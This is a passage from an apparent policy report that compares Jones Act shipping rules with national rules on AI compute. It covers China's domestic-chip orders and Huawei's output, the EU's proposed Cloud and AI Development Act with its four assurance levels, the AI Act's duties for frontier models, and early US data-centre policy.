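Operators' main complaint is that the waiver discourages investment in new ships. The Shipbuilders Council of America, in *Jones Act Waiver Impact to Industry*, reports that an investment platform halted a planned capital raise of about $1 billion because of the waiver, and that talks with yards about new tankers stalled. A vice president of the shipping company Crowley told senators that with another extension "investment will flee", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Blasts Trump's Suspension of the Jones Act*. These sources all want the waiver to end. The Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026) is more neutral, but it cites only one unnamed water transport company in the New York region that had paused domestic shipping investment because of the waivers.

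The mechanism is easy to see in the earlier tanker example. An American-built tanker costs about $19.2 million a year more to finance and operate than a foreign one, and the owner recovers this through higher freight on protected routes. If the owner expects the government to suspend the Act in one year out of five, and freight to fall to the foreign level in that year, the other four years must make up the difference:

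$19.2 million ÷ 0.8 = $24 million a year

The premium rises by a quarter, which makes a new American ship even harder to justify. The example overstates what happened in 2026, because the war raised foreign rates and American tankers stayed competitive, with one carrying Alaskan crude to South Korea. The waiver does harm if it outlasts the high rates, so the repeated extensions matter more to investors than the original 60 days. Navigistics says customers already use the waiver to negotiate lower freight rates with Jones Act operators.

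A three-part rule for compute would face the same pressure. If domestic factories could not make enough accelerators, developers would ask for exemptions as soon as a war or a rival's progress made the shortage urgent, and a government worried about falling behind would find it hard to refuse. Investors would know this before funding a factory. They would be worse off than shipowners, because a tanker can earn back a lost year over 25 years of service, while a generation of AI chips sells for only a few years before a better one replaces it.

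## China: domestic chips and locally owned cloud operators

In late 2025, Chinese regulators ordered state-funded data centres to use domestic accelerators. By the next summer, they were preparing to let the largest AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia chips to relieve a shortage. These orders and older limits on foreign ownership of cloud services are probably the closest existing equivalent to a three-part rule for compute, though no single Chinese law contains all three tests. The ownership and operation tests come from telecoms licensing, while the build test consists mostly of unpublished orders that reporters learned of from unnamed sources.

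| Test | Jones Act | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build | An American yard makes every major part of the hull | Domestic accelerators in new data centres with state money; rationed imports for the largest private companies |
| Ownership | Citizens hold at least 75 percent | Foreign investors largely shut out of cloud licences, except in pilot areas |
| Operation | US flag and mostly American crew | A local licence holder runs the service under Chinese law |

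### Who may own and run a cloud

Chinese regulators treat renting out servers as a telecoms service, so a company that sells data-centre or cloud capacity needs a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Foreign investors may own at most half of a company in most licensed online services. The limit was stricter in practice for data centres and clouds. China did not open that category to foreign investors when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the ministry gave licences only to Chinese companies and some joint ventures with investors from Hong Kong or Macau.

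Amazon and Microsoft therefore reached Chinese customers through local operators. Sinnet runs Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, Ningxia Western Cloud Data runs a second in the north-west, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Chinese cloud. The American company supplies the technology and the brand, while the local company holds the licence and signs contracts with customers. In 2017 Amazon sold Sinnet the physical equipment of the Beijing region for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, because Chinese law barred Amazon from owning some of the hardware.

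The arrangement is nearly the reverse of the Jones Act's leasing exception, which lets a foreign finance company own an American coastal tanker if it leases the ship to an American operator. Amazon may not own the servers but keeps the software that runs on them. In both cases a local company physically controls the equipment, and some of the income presumably goes abroad.

Companies have found gaps in the Chinese rules too. The licence covers services sold to others, so a developer that builds a cluster only for its own models generally doesn't need one. Private internet groups such as Alibaba satisfy the ownership limit on paper. Chinese citizens own the company that holds the licence, and contracts pass control and profits to a parent in the Cayman Islands whose shares foreigners can buy. The Jones Act forbids foreign control by contract, but Chinese regulators have tolerated it for more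 than twenty years, perhaps because the founders and managers are Chinese and live within reach of the authorities.

In April 2024 the ministry also relaxed the ownership test, announcing a pilot that removed the foreign-ownership cap on data centres and several other online services in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. The company and its equipment must be in the pilot area. Early in 2025 the ministry approved the first 13 foreign-invested companies. It apparently believes that it can supervise a wholly foreign-owned operator whose machines are in China, which supports the earlier argument that a state's control over compute comes mostly from territorial jurisdiction.

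### Orders to use domestic chips

China has tightened its equivalent of the Jones Act's domestic-build requirement. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters article carried by Free Malaysia Today, described guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. Regulators told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters' two sources did not name the regulator and did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

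The ban could cover most of the industry, because most Chinese data centres had received state funding. AI data centres had drawn over $100 billion of it since 2021, by Reuters' count. At least one private company halted a project in the north-west that it had planned around Nvidia chips. The entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, *China* (2025), lists the ban as in force, but it dates from the day of the Reuters report.

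A month later Washington gave Chinese developers an alternative by allowing Nvidia to sell them the H200. This older chip is still about six times as powerful as the H20, the best one Nvidia could previously offer in China, according to TRT World. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes the resulting argument in the Chinese press between those who wanted the chips for faster AI development and those who wanted to build up domestic suppliers.

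Beijing changed its position on Nvidia H200 purchases several times. In January 2026 it froze them and then limited them to special cases, with state-owned companies, government agencies and critical infrastructure still barred, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*. At the end of that month, MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had initial approval for several hundred thousand chips if they bought 30 domestic chips for every 70 from Nvidia.

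Few of those chips seem to have arrived. Liu wrote in July, in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*, that Beijing had until then withheld permission in order to protect domestic chipmakers. According to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), the new plan let the largest companies import fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what they had requested, and use them only for training on public data.

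A draft plan from June 2026 comes closest to combining the three tests. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the state planning commission wants to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, would operate most of it, and local suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology. That would leave up to 20 percent for imports, far more than the 1.5 percent foreign steelwork that the US Coast Guard allows in a hull.

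### What counts as a Chinese chip

Chips that count as domestic in China can contain foreign parts, as can ships built in Philadelphia. Huawei, a telecoms equipment company, is also China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. The teardown found processing dies from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and smuggled others.

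Huawei's 2026 output uses more Chinese components than before, but part of it still depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips. About 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably use ordinary Chinese memory, and another 240,000 are 950DTs, a faster version with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 510,000, about a third of the total, depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI.

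Under the reported orders, a chip's eligibility depends on who supplies it, so an Ascend 910C passes. A test based on parts would have disqualified many of the chips in China's largest "domestic" data centres. The Chinese and Coast Guard rules allow foreign parts for much the same reason, which is that the domestic industry could not deliver without them.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei owns one of China's largest AI sites, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee.

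Huawei does not publish the figure, so Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI inferred it from satellite photographs. They identified the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much electricity the computers inside could use. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, with capacity for 286 megawatts. Blurred fans and water vapour in the images indicated that three of them were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a public database, then reduces the capacity to match the district's reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent, leaving 170 megawatts in use.

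To work out which chips draw this power, Cottier and Bye matched each building's opening date to Huawei's estimated sales four months earlier. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. To compare different chips, they converted them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would give the same peak output. One 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100:

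105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That interval is 3 to 13 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2. The type of chip is probably the least certain part of the calculation, because satellite images can't show it.

| Site | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
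|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 221 | 557 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,175 |

The Ulanqab figures come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and show that Horinger isn't China's largest site. VNET, formerly 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's cloud in China, and the chips at Ulanqab may belong to ByteDance. The Memphis figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Memphis site second, behind one in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic.

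Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger. Energy is abundant in China, so this matters less there than it would in Europe. The chip shortage is harder to get around. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

### Huawei's output and price

The gap is wider nationally than between single sites. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's 2026 production is a quarter as many chips as Nvidia's, each about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300, which gives Huawei roughly 25 times less computing power. Huawei's output for the year is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 alone already holds, while Nvidia's is about 23 million. Huawei's real position is probably somewhat worse, because its less mature software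 leaves more of each chip idle.

Price is the closest parallel to the ships. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the data centres come to about $38 million per megawatt at all three sites, so they don't help with the comparison. At Epoch's chip prices of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300 and an assumed $20,000 for a Huawei Ascend 950DT, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Memory bandwidth, which limits many tasks when a model is answering users, is about the same per dollar on both chips. The extra cost of buying domestic therefore lies between nothing and the fourfold price of an American tanker, depending on the work.

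### Serving models and training them

The best evidence for domestic chips came in December 2026, when DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 hardware. DeepSeek said this system already handles substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Most of the input was already cached from earlier requests, which makes such speeds much easier to reach.

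According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, DeepSeek also put the revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per card per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card working constantly would earn back Epoch AI's assumed price in seven weeks, before electricity, buildings and staff. Two busy hours are a poor basis for estimating a year's revenue, but the figures suggest that serving a model on Huawei chips can make money.

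TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site with half as many Ascend 950DTs as Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to serve models on these chips and has no current plan to train on them. Beijing's H200 ration likewise reserves Nvidia chips for training and leaves other work to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented.

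Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery and services group, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The developer Z.ai has opened a one-gigawatt data centre built entirely on Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would need about 476,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's yearly output, so the site is probably far from full. Tom's Hardware also notes that China can put up such a building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

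### Which effects come from the domestic rules

These numbers show a protected industry falling further behind, as American shipbuilding did under the Jones Act, but here the main cause is US export controls. American shipyards could buy any machine tool they wanted, while the controls keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's newer chips. Epoch AI finds that SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and expects this to last until 2030. China would face the same limit even without a build test.

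The controls also reduce what Chinese developers lose under the build test. A New York fuel buyer gives up a cheap foreign tanker that is ready to sail, but a Chinese developer can't legally import Nvidia's best chips anyway, so Beijing's rules take away only the second-best foreign option. Nvidia told Reuters that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to zero by November 2025. American controls and Beijing's earlier discouragement of purchases caused most of that fall, before the order on state-funded data centres could have had much effect.

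The H200 ration allows a rough estimate of how much computing power the Chinese rules withhold on their own. If the ration was close to 200,000 chips, the companies had asked for more than 400,000, and Beijing withheld over 200,000. Since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, that is over 200,000 H100-equivalents, or at least 23 percent of Huawei's output for 2026. This is a serious loss for developers short of compute, but it is small compared with what the American controls withhold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

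But the rules also gave domestic chipmakers customers. Reuters noted in 2025 that Chinese chips rivalled some of Nvidia's but sold poorly because developers were used to Nvidia's software. An order that rules out foreign chips gives developers a reason to fix the software for domestic ones. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe DeepSeek's engineers doing this in September 2026, when they adapted a series of their programming tools to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei lacked a leading AI developer to prove its chips, and DeepSeek could not buy the compute it needed. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. It is hard to say how much of this the domestic rules caused, since American controls also pushed DeepSeek toward domestic chips.

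By late 2026 protection was no longer adding sales. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei could not meet demand at home. By December, however, it was selling Ascend computing abroad as a cloud service. SMIC's most advanced stable production line was running at more than 93 percent of capacity. A factory that already sells everything it can make gains little from a rule that forces people to buy from it, except perhaps the confidence to invest in the next factory.

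That confidence is better founded than an American shipbuilder's. Huawei can spread its fixed costs over more than a million chips a year, and it has domestic rivals, including Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame. *China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026) describes cloud providers and developers looking for domestic systems that can handle both training and serving. The state adds subsidies to protection, as Washington did for its shipyards until the 1980s. Beijing also adjusts its rule by percentage and by customer, whereas under the Jones Act, Congress or the Pentagon can only suspend the requirement for a named ship or for everyone.

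These differences make China a poor test of whether a domestic-build requirement alone creates an industry, because China has never tried one without subsidies and a large home market. A smaller state that copied only the order on chips should expect a result closer to the Jones Act fleet.

### What the state can see and control

China has a good deal of authority over its compute, but most of it comes from rules other than the chip orders, which were not meant for overseeing training. Through data-centre licensing, the ministry knows who sells computing power and can shut an operator down. Since 2022, services that recommend content to large audiences have had to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Rules from 2023 extended this requirement to generative AI. A provider whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security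 assessment and file its algorithm before launch, and must explain the source, scale and type of its training data if inspectors ask.

These filings come late in a model's development and mainly cover its outputs. The 2023 rules exempt models that are not offered to the Chinese public, so the filing system does not require developers to give notice of a large training run. The American measures of mid-2026 have the same gap. A rule that closed it could apply to clusters of either Nvidia or Huawei chips.

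Officials also have power that no statute describes. In November 2025, regulators whom the sources would not name ordered companies to remove installed hardware from half-built data centres. The regulators published no text, but companies complied because the state had funded the projects and the buildings were in China. The draft national network would extend this power, since China Mobile and China Telecom would hold usage records from which an official could estimate the size of a training run. State ownership and operation would make this possible, but they would also give a government that is racing to catch up a reason to overlook problems at its own sites. Heim and colleagues warn of a similar problem when providers and developers share interests.

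The build test protects the state against the chip's maker. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden functions for tracking them or switching them off, which Nvidia denied. Using Huawei chips removes that worry, or at least means that Chinese police can reach the maker. It also prevents a foreign government from stopping a Chinese cluster by cutting off spare parts. Both advantages help the state keep its compute running, but they don't help it find out what a developer is training.

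The strictest reported conditions on training in China apply to foreign chips. A company that wants H200s must ask permission, say in effect how many it needs, use them for training and keep customer data off them. Beijing can impose these terms because the chips are scarce and it can block them at the border. Private companies that buy Huawei's Ascend chips do not seem to face comparable conditions. If Huawei ever made enough of them, China would no longer need to import chips, and Beijing would lose this form of control.

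China's rules on buildings, operators and chips don't cover the accelerators that Chinese developers rent abroad. This business is large enough that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). To oversee a training run on those machines, Beijing would have to use its authority over the developer instead of the site.

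## The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June as COM(2026) 502, would grade cloud services by how independent they are of countries outside the EU and require public bodies to buy services with a suitable grade. It is the EU's main plan for reducing dependence on foreign computing, but it doesn't require anyone to use European chips, and the EU has no AI chipmaker on Huawei's scale. The upper levels of the four grades, called Union assurance levels, include ownership and operation tests that are in some ways stricter than those of the Jones Act. A private company training a frontier model could ignore the grades. The EU law that does cover frontier training is the AI Act of 2024, which applies to models sold in the EU.

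### The market and the risks behind the proposal

EU providers held 29 percent of the European cloud market in 2017 and 15 percent in 2022, and their share has not recovered since. Three non-EU companies have over 70 percent. The Commission doesn't name them, but they are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The American coastal fleet lost ships as it declined, whereas European cloud providers have probably grown while losing share to faster-growing rivals. The Commission describes the cloud market as growing significantly, and a provider whose share halves still earns more if the market more than doubles.

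The Commission sees two main risks in this dependence. A foreign government could order a provider to hand over data or make it cut off a service. The American CLOUD Act creates the first risk. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

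The second risk looked more real nine days after the proposal came out, when a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* treats the suspension as a demonstration of Europe's dependence. The proposal would not have helped much, because its definition of a cloud service covers the delivery of an AI system over a network but excludes the system itself and the underlying model. A service could apparently reach the highest level while offering an American model that its developer could withdraw.

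### SecNumCloud and the stalled EU certificate

France already had rules of this kind. SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services, has required protection from non-European law since 2022. The provider must have its head office in the EU. Non-EU shareholders may each hold at most 24 percent of the capital or votes, and together at most 39 percent.

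American technology can still qualify. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software, and ANSSI approved one of its services in December 2025. Amazon has a similar division of work in China.

An attempt to apply such ownership rules across the EU failed. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has spent years developing a certification scheme for cloud services, and some drafts would have reserved the top grade for providers under European control. France supported this requirement, while the Netherlands and several other governments opposed it. A 2024 draft dropped it despite protests from companies including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Airbus. The EU has still not adopted the scheme. The Commission now argues that certification suits technical security but not sovereignty, so it has moved the ownership rules into the new Act and plans to resume work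 on the technical certificate.

### The four assurance levels

The criteria appear in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A provider that fails a requirement at one level can't qualify for a higher one.

Level 1 is mainly about location. The provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its equipment and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. Support staff may work elsewhere under safeguards, and a foreign company may own the provider. The only restriction on the owner's country is that a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that no law or practice there makes it report software flaws to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. The clause doesn't mention China, but China has had such a law since 2021, so even level 1 would probably be closed to Alibaba and Huawei.

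Level 2 adds rules for staff and software. Everyone who helps provide the service must work in the EU, and a public body may ask for EU citizens. A foreign owner may still control the provider if the provider proves that the owner can't read customer data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that European law doesn't accept. The provider must also give an auditor a complete list of its software components. For foreign components, it has to block remote features that could disrupt the service, allow audits of security-relevant source code and have a plan for replacing the supplier.

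Level 3 introduces a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, not on where the equipment is. Neither the provider nor the subcontractors involved in the service may be controlled by a non-EU country or company, unless the Commission has recognised that country. All staff involved must be EU citizens. The Jones Act is less strict about crews, since up to a quarter of the sailors below officer rank may be foreigners.

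Level 4 removes the exception for recognised countries and comes closest to a build test, though only for software. No foreign company may have effective control over a component's design, maintenance or future development. A service that relied on proprietary American software would fail, even if a European company ran it. The same service might pass level 3, because joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify under the audit rules, apparently at that level.

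| Level | Build test | Ownership test | Operation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Foreign owners allowed, with the restriction on flaw-reporting laws | Equipment and data in the EU; some support from outside |
| 2 | None for hardware; full list of software components | Foreign owners allowed if they can't read data or stop the service | Equipment, staff and support in the EU; EU citizens on request |
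| 3 | As level 2 | No foreign control, except from recognised countries | As level 2, but EU citizens only |
| 4 | None for hardware; no foreign control of software | No foreign control | As level 3 |

The annex expressly excludes hardware from the criteria at every level, so a level 4 cluster could consist entirely of Nvidia accelerators made in Taiwan. Public buyers would have to give some credit for European content when they buy innovative cloud services and AI systems. The Commission suggests at most 15 of 120 points, or 12.5 percent, for several kinds of European contribution, including hardware. The credit may not decide the contract. A European accelerator that was clearly slower or more expensive would therefore gain little from it, and buyers would avoid the kind of price gap that the Jones Act imposes on coastal carriers.

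The proposal's ownership test has no fixed percentage like the Jones Act's requirement of 75 percent American ownership. It borrows its definition of control from the EU's defence fund, where control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Auditors would trace every holding of 5 percent or more to its ultimate owners. They would also look at veto rights, board appointments, and loans or long supply contracts that give someone similar power. This should catch the layered holding companies that can dilute American ownership of a coastal ship. But the outcome is harder to predict than under a stock percentage, which a lawyer can calculate in advance, because two auditors might disagree about whether an investor has decisive influence.

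### Self-assessment, audits and recognised countries

A provider seeking level 1 assesses itself and signs a statement of conformity. Its national authority has 60 days to check the evidence, and authorities in other member states then have 60 days to object. If the provider is a small or medium-sized company, its statement takes effect throughout the EU without any check.

For levels 2 to 4, the provider hires and pays an independent auditor. The auditor must have access to the provider's premises and data, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Firms that have recently sold the provider related non-audit services cannot serve as its auditor. The provider must submit the audit for review each year. The national authority makes the final decision, but it would rely heavily on the auditor's work, much as the Coast Guard relied on ABS, the private body that surveyed El Faro. The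 proposal tells governments to give their authorities enough staff and technical expertise, though funding this is harder than requiring it.

Only the member state where a provider has its main establishment may enforce the rules against it. That state's role is like that of a ship's flag state, and a provider might choose a country with a lenient authority. Before recognition, other states can object and take the dispute to the Commission for a binding decision. Afterwards, they can only ask the home authority to investigate, and it has two months to reply.

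The Commission could recognise foreign countries whose companies may apply for level 3. A country would need, among other things:

- an EU decision that its data protection is adequate
- no law that would force a provider to hand over data in conflict with EU rules, or to disrupt its service
- no measures that impede the supply of the latest technology
- an open cloud market and equal access to public contracts for EU companies

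The United States would struggle to meet these conditions because of the CLOUD Act, its sanctions laws and its export controls. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its plans, look like stronger candidates, but even they might have trouble if their sanctions went beyond the EU's.

### What public bodies would have to buy

Every public body would need a cloud service of at least level 1. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, each government would also have to identify the public activities that matter for public order, in fields such as defence, policing, justice and health, and assign each one to level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it found inadequate. A body whose current service did not meet the required level would have up to 12 months to switch.

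A buyer could depart from the rules if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would come at "disproportionate cost". The Jones Act has no equivalent to the last exception, since a high price alone doesn't justify a waiver. The exception protects public budgets but weakens the guarantee of demand that European providers would want before investing.

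Private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking could voluntarily make similar assessments, and the Commission could later make them compulsory. The Commission also expects regulated industries to follow the example of public buyers. None of this would oblige an AI developer to rent from a European provider.

The part of the proposal that would add the most computing capacity would require governments to designate zones where data centres get permits within 12 months. This is part of a plan to triple EU capacity in five to seven years. The zones have no nationality test, so Amazon could build there on the same legal terms as a French company.

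### The dispute over the ownership test

Non-EU companies object to the headquarters test. In June the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, called the proposal discriminatory. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the association's complaint. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the proposal and that most accusations of discrimination come from outside the EU.

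Level 3 treats providers differently based on their owners' nationality. This raises a legal question because the EU has promised foreign companies access to public contracts under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public order. The Commission relies on that exception, which helps explain why the higher levels apply only to activities linked to public order.

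The objection that the proposal would fragment the market is weaker. National schemes such as SecNumCloud already divide it, and a service recognised under the proposal would be recognised in all 27 countries. Some division would remain because each government would make its own risk assessment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. One country could ask for level 3 for its hospitals while its neighbour accepted level 2.

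Other critics think the proposal would change too little. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a European think tank, and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, conclude that it is more likely to preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would need only level 1, which American companies could reach through European subsidiaries. Level 2 would also leave room for the "sovereign cloud" packages that American providers sell with local partners.

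The Commission's text supports Warso and Irion on this point. The Commission says providers' existing sovereign packages don't solve the problem of foreign laws, yet level 2 would accept a foreign-controlled provider that could show enough safeguards. The audit evidence includes proof that the provider is legally, technically and operationally unable to comply with a foreign request for data. Encryption and local staff might make compliance technically impossible, but a subsidiary can't easily escape its parent's legal duties. Few American-owned services would pass level 2 if auditors applied that condition literally, but if auditors accepted technical barriers alone, Warso and Irion would probably be right.

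Warso and Irion want to extend the higher levels beyond public order, or at least to define public order broadly. That would give European providers more customers but make the trade-law exception harder to defend. They also want the assessment to cover critical hardware. If it required European accelerators, and not just disclosure, public buyers would face the same problem as with American gas carriers, where the rule protected builders that had no such ships to sell.

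European providers don't all want the strictest version. Connect Europe (2026), the association of large telecoms operators, welcomed the proposal and asked for sovereignty requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". Its members include Deutsche Telekom and Orange, which protested in 2024 against dropping the ownership rules from the EU certificate. Such companies compete with American cloud providers but also resell their services, so a very strict test could hurt as well as help them.

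### Parliament and Council in November 2026

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve the Act. On 11 November, two members of Parliament in charge of the Act presented changes that they said would give Europe greater control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

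Their draft would tighten the ownership and audit rules, according to Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*. It would close loopholes, make national risk assessments more consistent and put more duties on private companies. Public authorities would have to justify choosing closed software over open source. Local residents would have a say before governments designated zones for data centres. Cattan, who supports these changes, cites a YouGov poll in seven European countries, where 60 to 80 percent of people wanted to limit large technology companies' ownership of data centres. A campaign group commissioned the poll, so the wording may have favoured that answer.

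The full Parliament had not yet voted on the draft. In the Council, the Irish presidency had produced two sets of amendments that were not yet public. Cattan suspects that the governments want to move back towards the Commission's version or weaken it, but that can't be checked until the amendments come out.

### How the AI Act reaches frontier training

The proposal would support frontier training without regulating it. Projects involving at least three member states could receive publicly funded computing time. The assurance levels would affect training only at levels 2 to 4, where providers could not use data generated by the service to train foreign companies' AI systems. An auditor would examine the provider's independence and have no reason to ask what a private customer was training.

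The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the developer instead. It places duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. The duties apply wherever the company is based, wherever it trained the model, and whatever the nationality of the cluster's owner. Port State control similarly covers any ship that enters a port.

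Every such developer must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order, so 5,000 accelerators could reach it in 60 days under the assumptions in the earlier example.

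Those 5,000 accelerators would be about 6 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, so the threshold now covers many models well behind the frontier. The threshold applies to total training compute, and the duty falls on the developer, so splitting a run among several cloud companies doesn't avoid it. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

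A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice for a model destined for the EU market can arrive before training ends. The developer must then reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. This cybersecurity duty gives the EU some say over the security of a cluster in another country without restricting who owns it.

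The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and other information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model through a software interface or the source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, as a last resort, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

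The AI Office has no power to enter a data centre in Texas or stop a training run there. Its leverage depends on the developer wanting European customers, and some developers have withheld models from Europe. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-processing models out of the EU, citing uncertainty about the bloc's rules. Withholding a dangerous model would protect Europeans from few of its risks, since someone could still steal its weights or use it against them from abroad.

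The AI Act also generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. If a company trained a powerful model on a cluster in France and used it only for its own research, the AI Act's duties would probably not apply, and the cloud proposal would not cover the training either. The EU and its member states have full territorial jurisdiction over that cluster, so they could require its operator, whatever its nationality, to report very large training runs.

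## United States rules on AI chips and data centres, January 2025 to November 2026

American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the country, and American companies design most of the accelerators in frontier training clusters. The US government can therefore set conditions on clusters abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration used this power, together with an offer of federal land, to keep the largest clusters in the United States or allied countries. The Trump administration abandoned both measures within seven months. By November 2026 the main American rule on overseas clusters depended on where the clusters' customers had their headquarters.

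### Federal land with conditions attached

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three federal sites for large AI data centres. Private companies would lease the land, pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their use. They would have to buy an appropriate share of their semiconductors from American factories and meet security standards. The order also called for evaluations of the national security risks of models developed on the sites.

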